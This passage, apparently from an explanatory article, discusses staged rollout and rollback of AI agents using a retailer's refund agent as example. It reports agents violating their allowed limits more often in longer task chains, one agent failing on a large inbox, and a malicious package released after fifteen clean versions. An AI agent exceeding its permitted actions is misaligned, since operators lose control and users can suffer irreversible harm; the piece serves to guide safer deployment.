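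People may also give an agent longer jobs as they come to trust it. Summer Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a small inbox before it failed on a large one. OpenAI found a similar pattern in tests of dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. Each test had a first task, several related tasks and a final task, and what the agent was allowed to do often changed along the way. The share of samples with a moderate violation of the agent's limits was 8.6% with five related tasks and 19.7% with ten. None had a severe violation, but a trial with only short sessions would have made the agent look safer than it was in longer ones.

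Attackers have little reason to target a product with 1,000 users and much more once it has millions. They can also wait before attacking. The publisher of postmark-mcp released 15 clean versions before the harmful one, so an organisation that gave the package more access after each good result would have given it the most access just before the attack.

If mistakes are visible and someone can repair them, the retailer doesn't need a perfect forecast from its pilot, because it can notice trouble later and return to the previous stage. Going back is much less useful when one action can delete the only backup or publish private records, because it only prevents the next such action. Those actions need fixed limits at every stage, however well earlier stages went.

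Reversing a rollout can also become harder over time. If the staff who used to handle refunds have left, the retailer can't easily take back 2,000 requests a day. It could permanently leave a random 5% of requests to staff to keep them in practice. Those 100 requests a day would also let the retailer keep comparing the agent's mistakes with people's after any pilot has ended.

The retailer can repeat the stages whenever the agent changes. If the agent gets a new model, staff can keep the old version in service while the new one handles the same requests in shadow mode. At 2,000 requests a day, the new version would process 6,000 in three days without sending any refunds.
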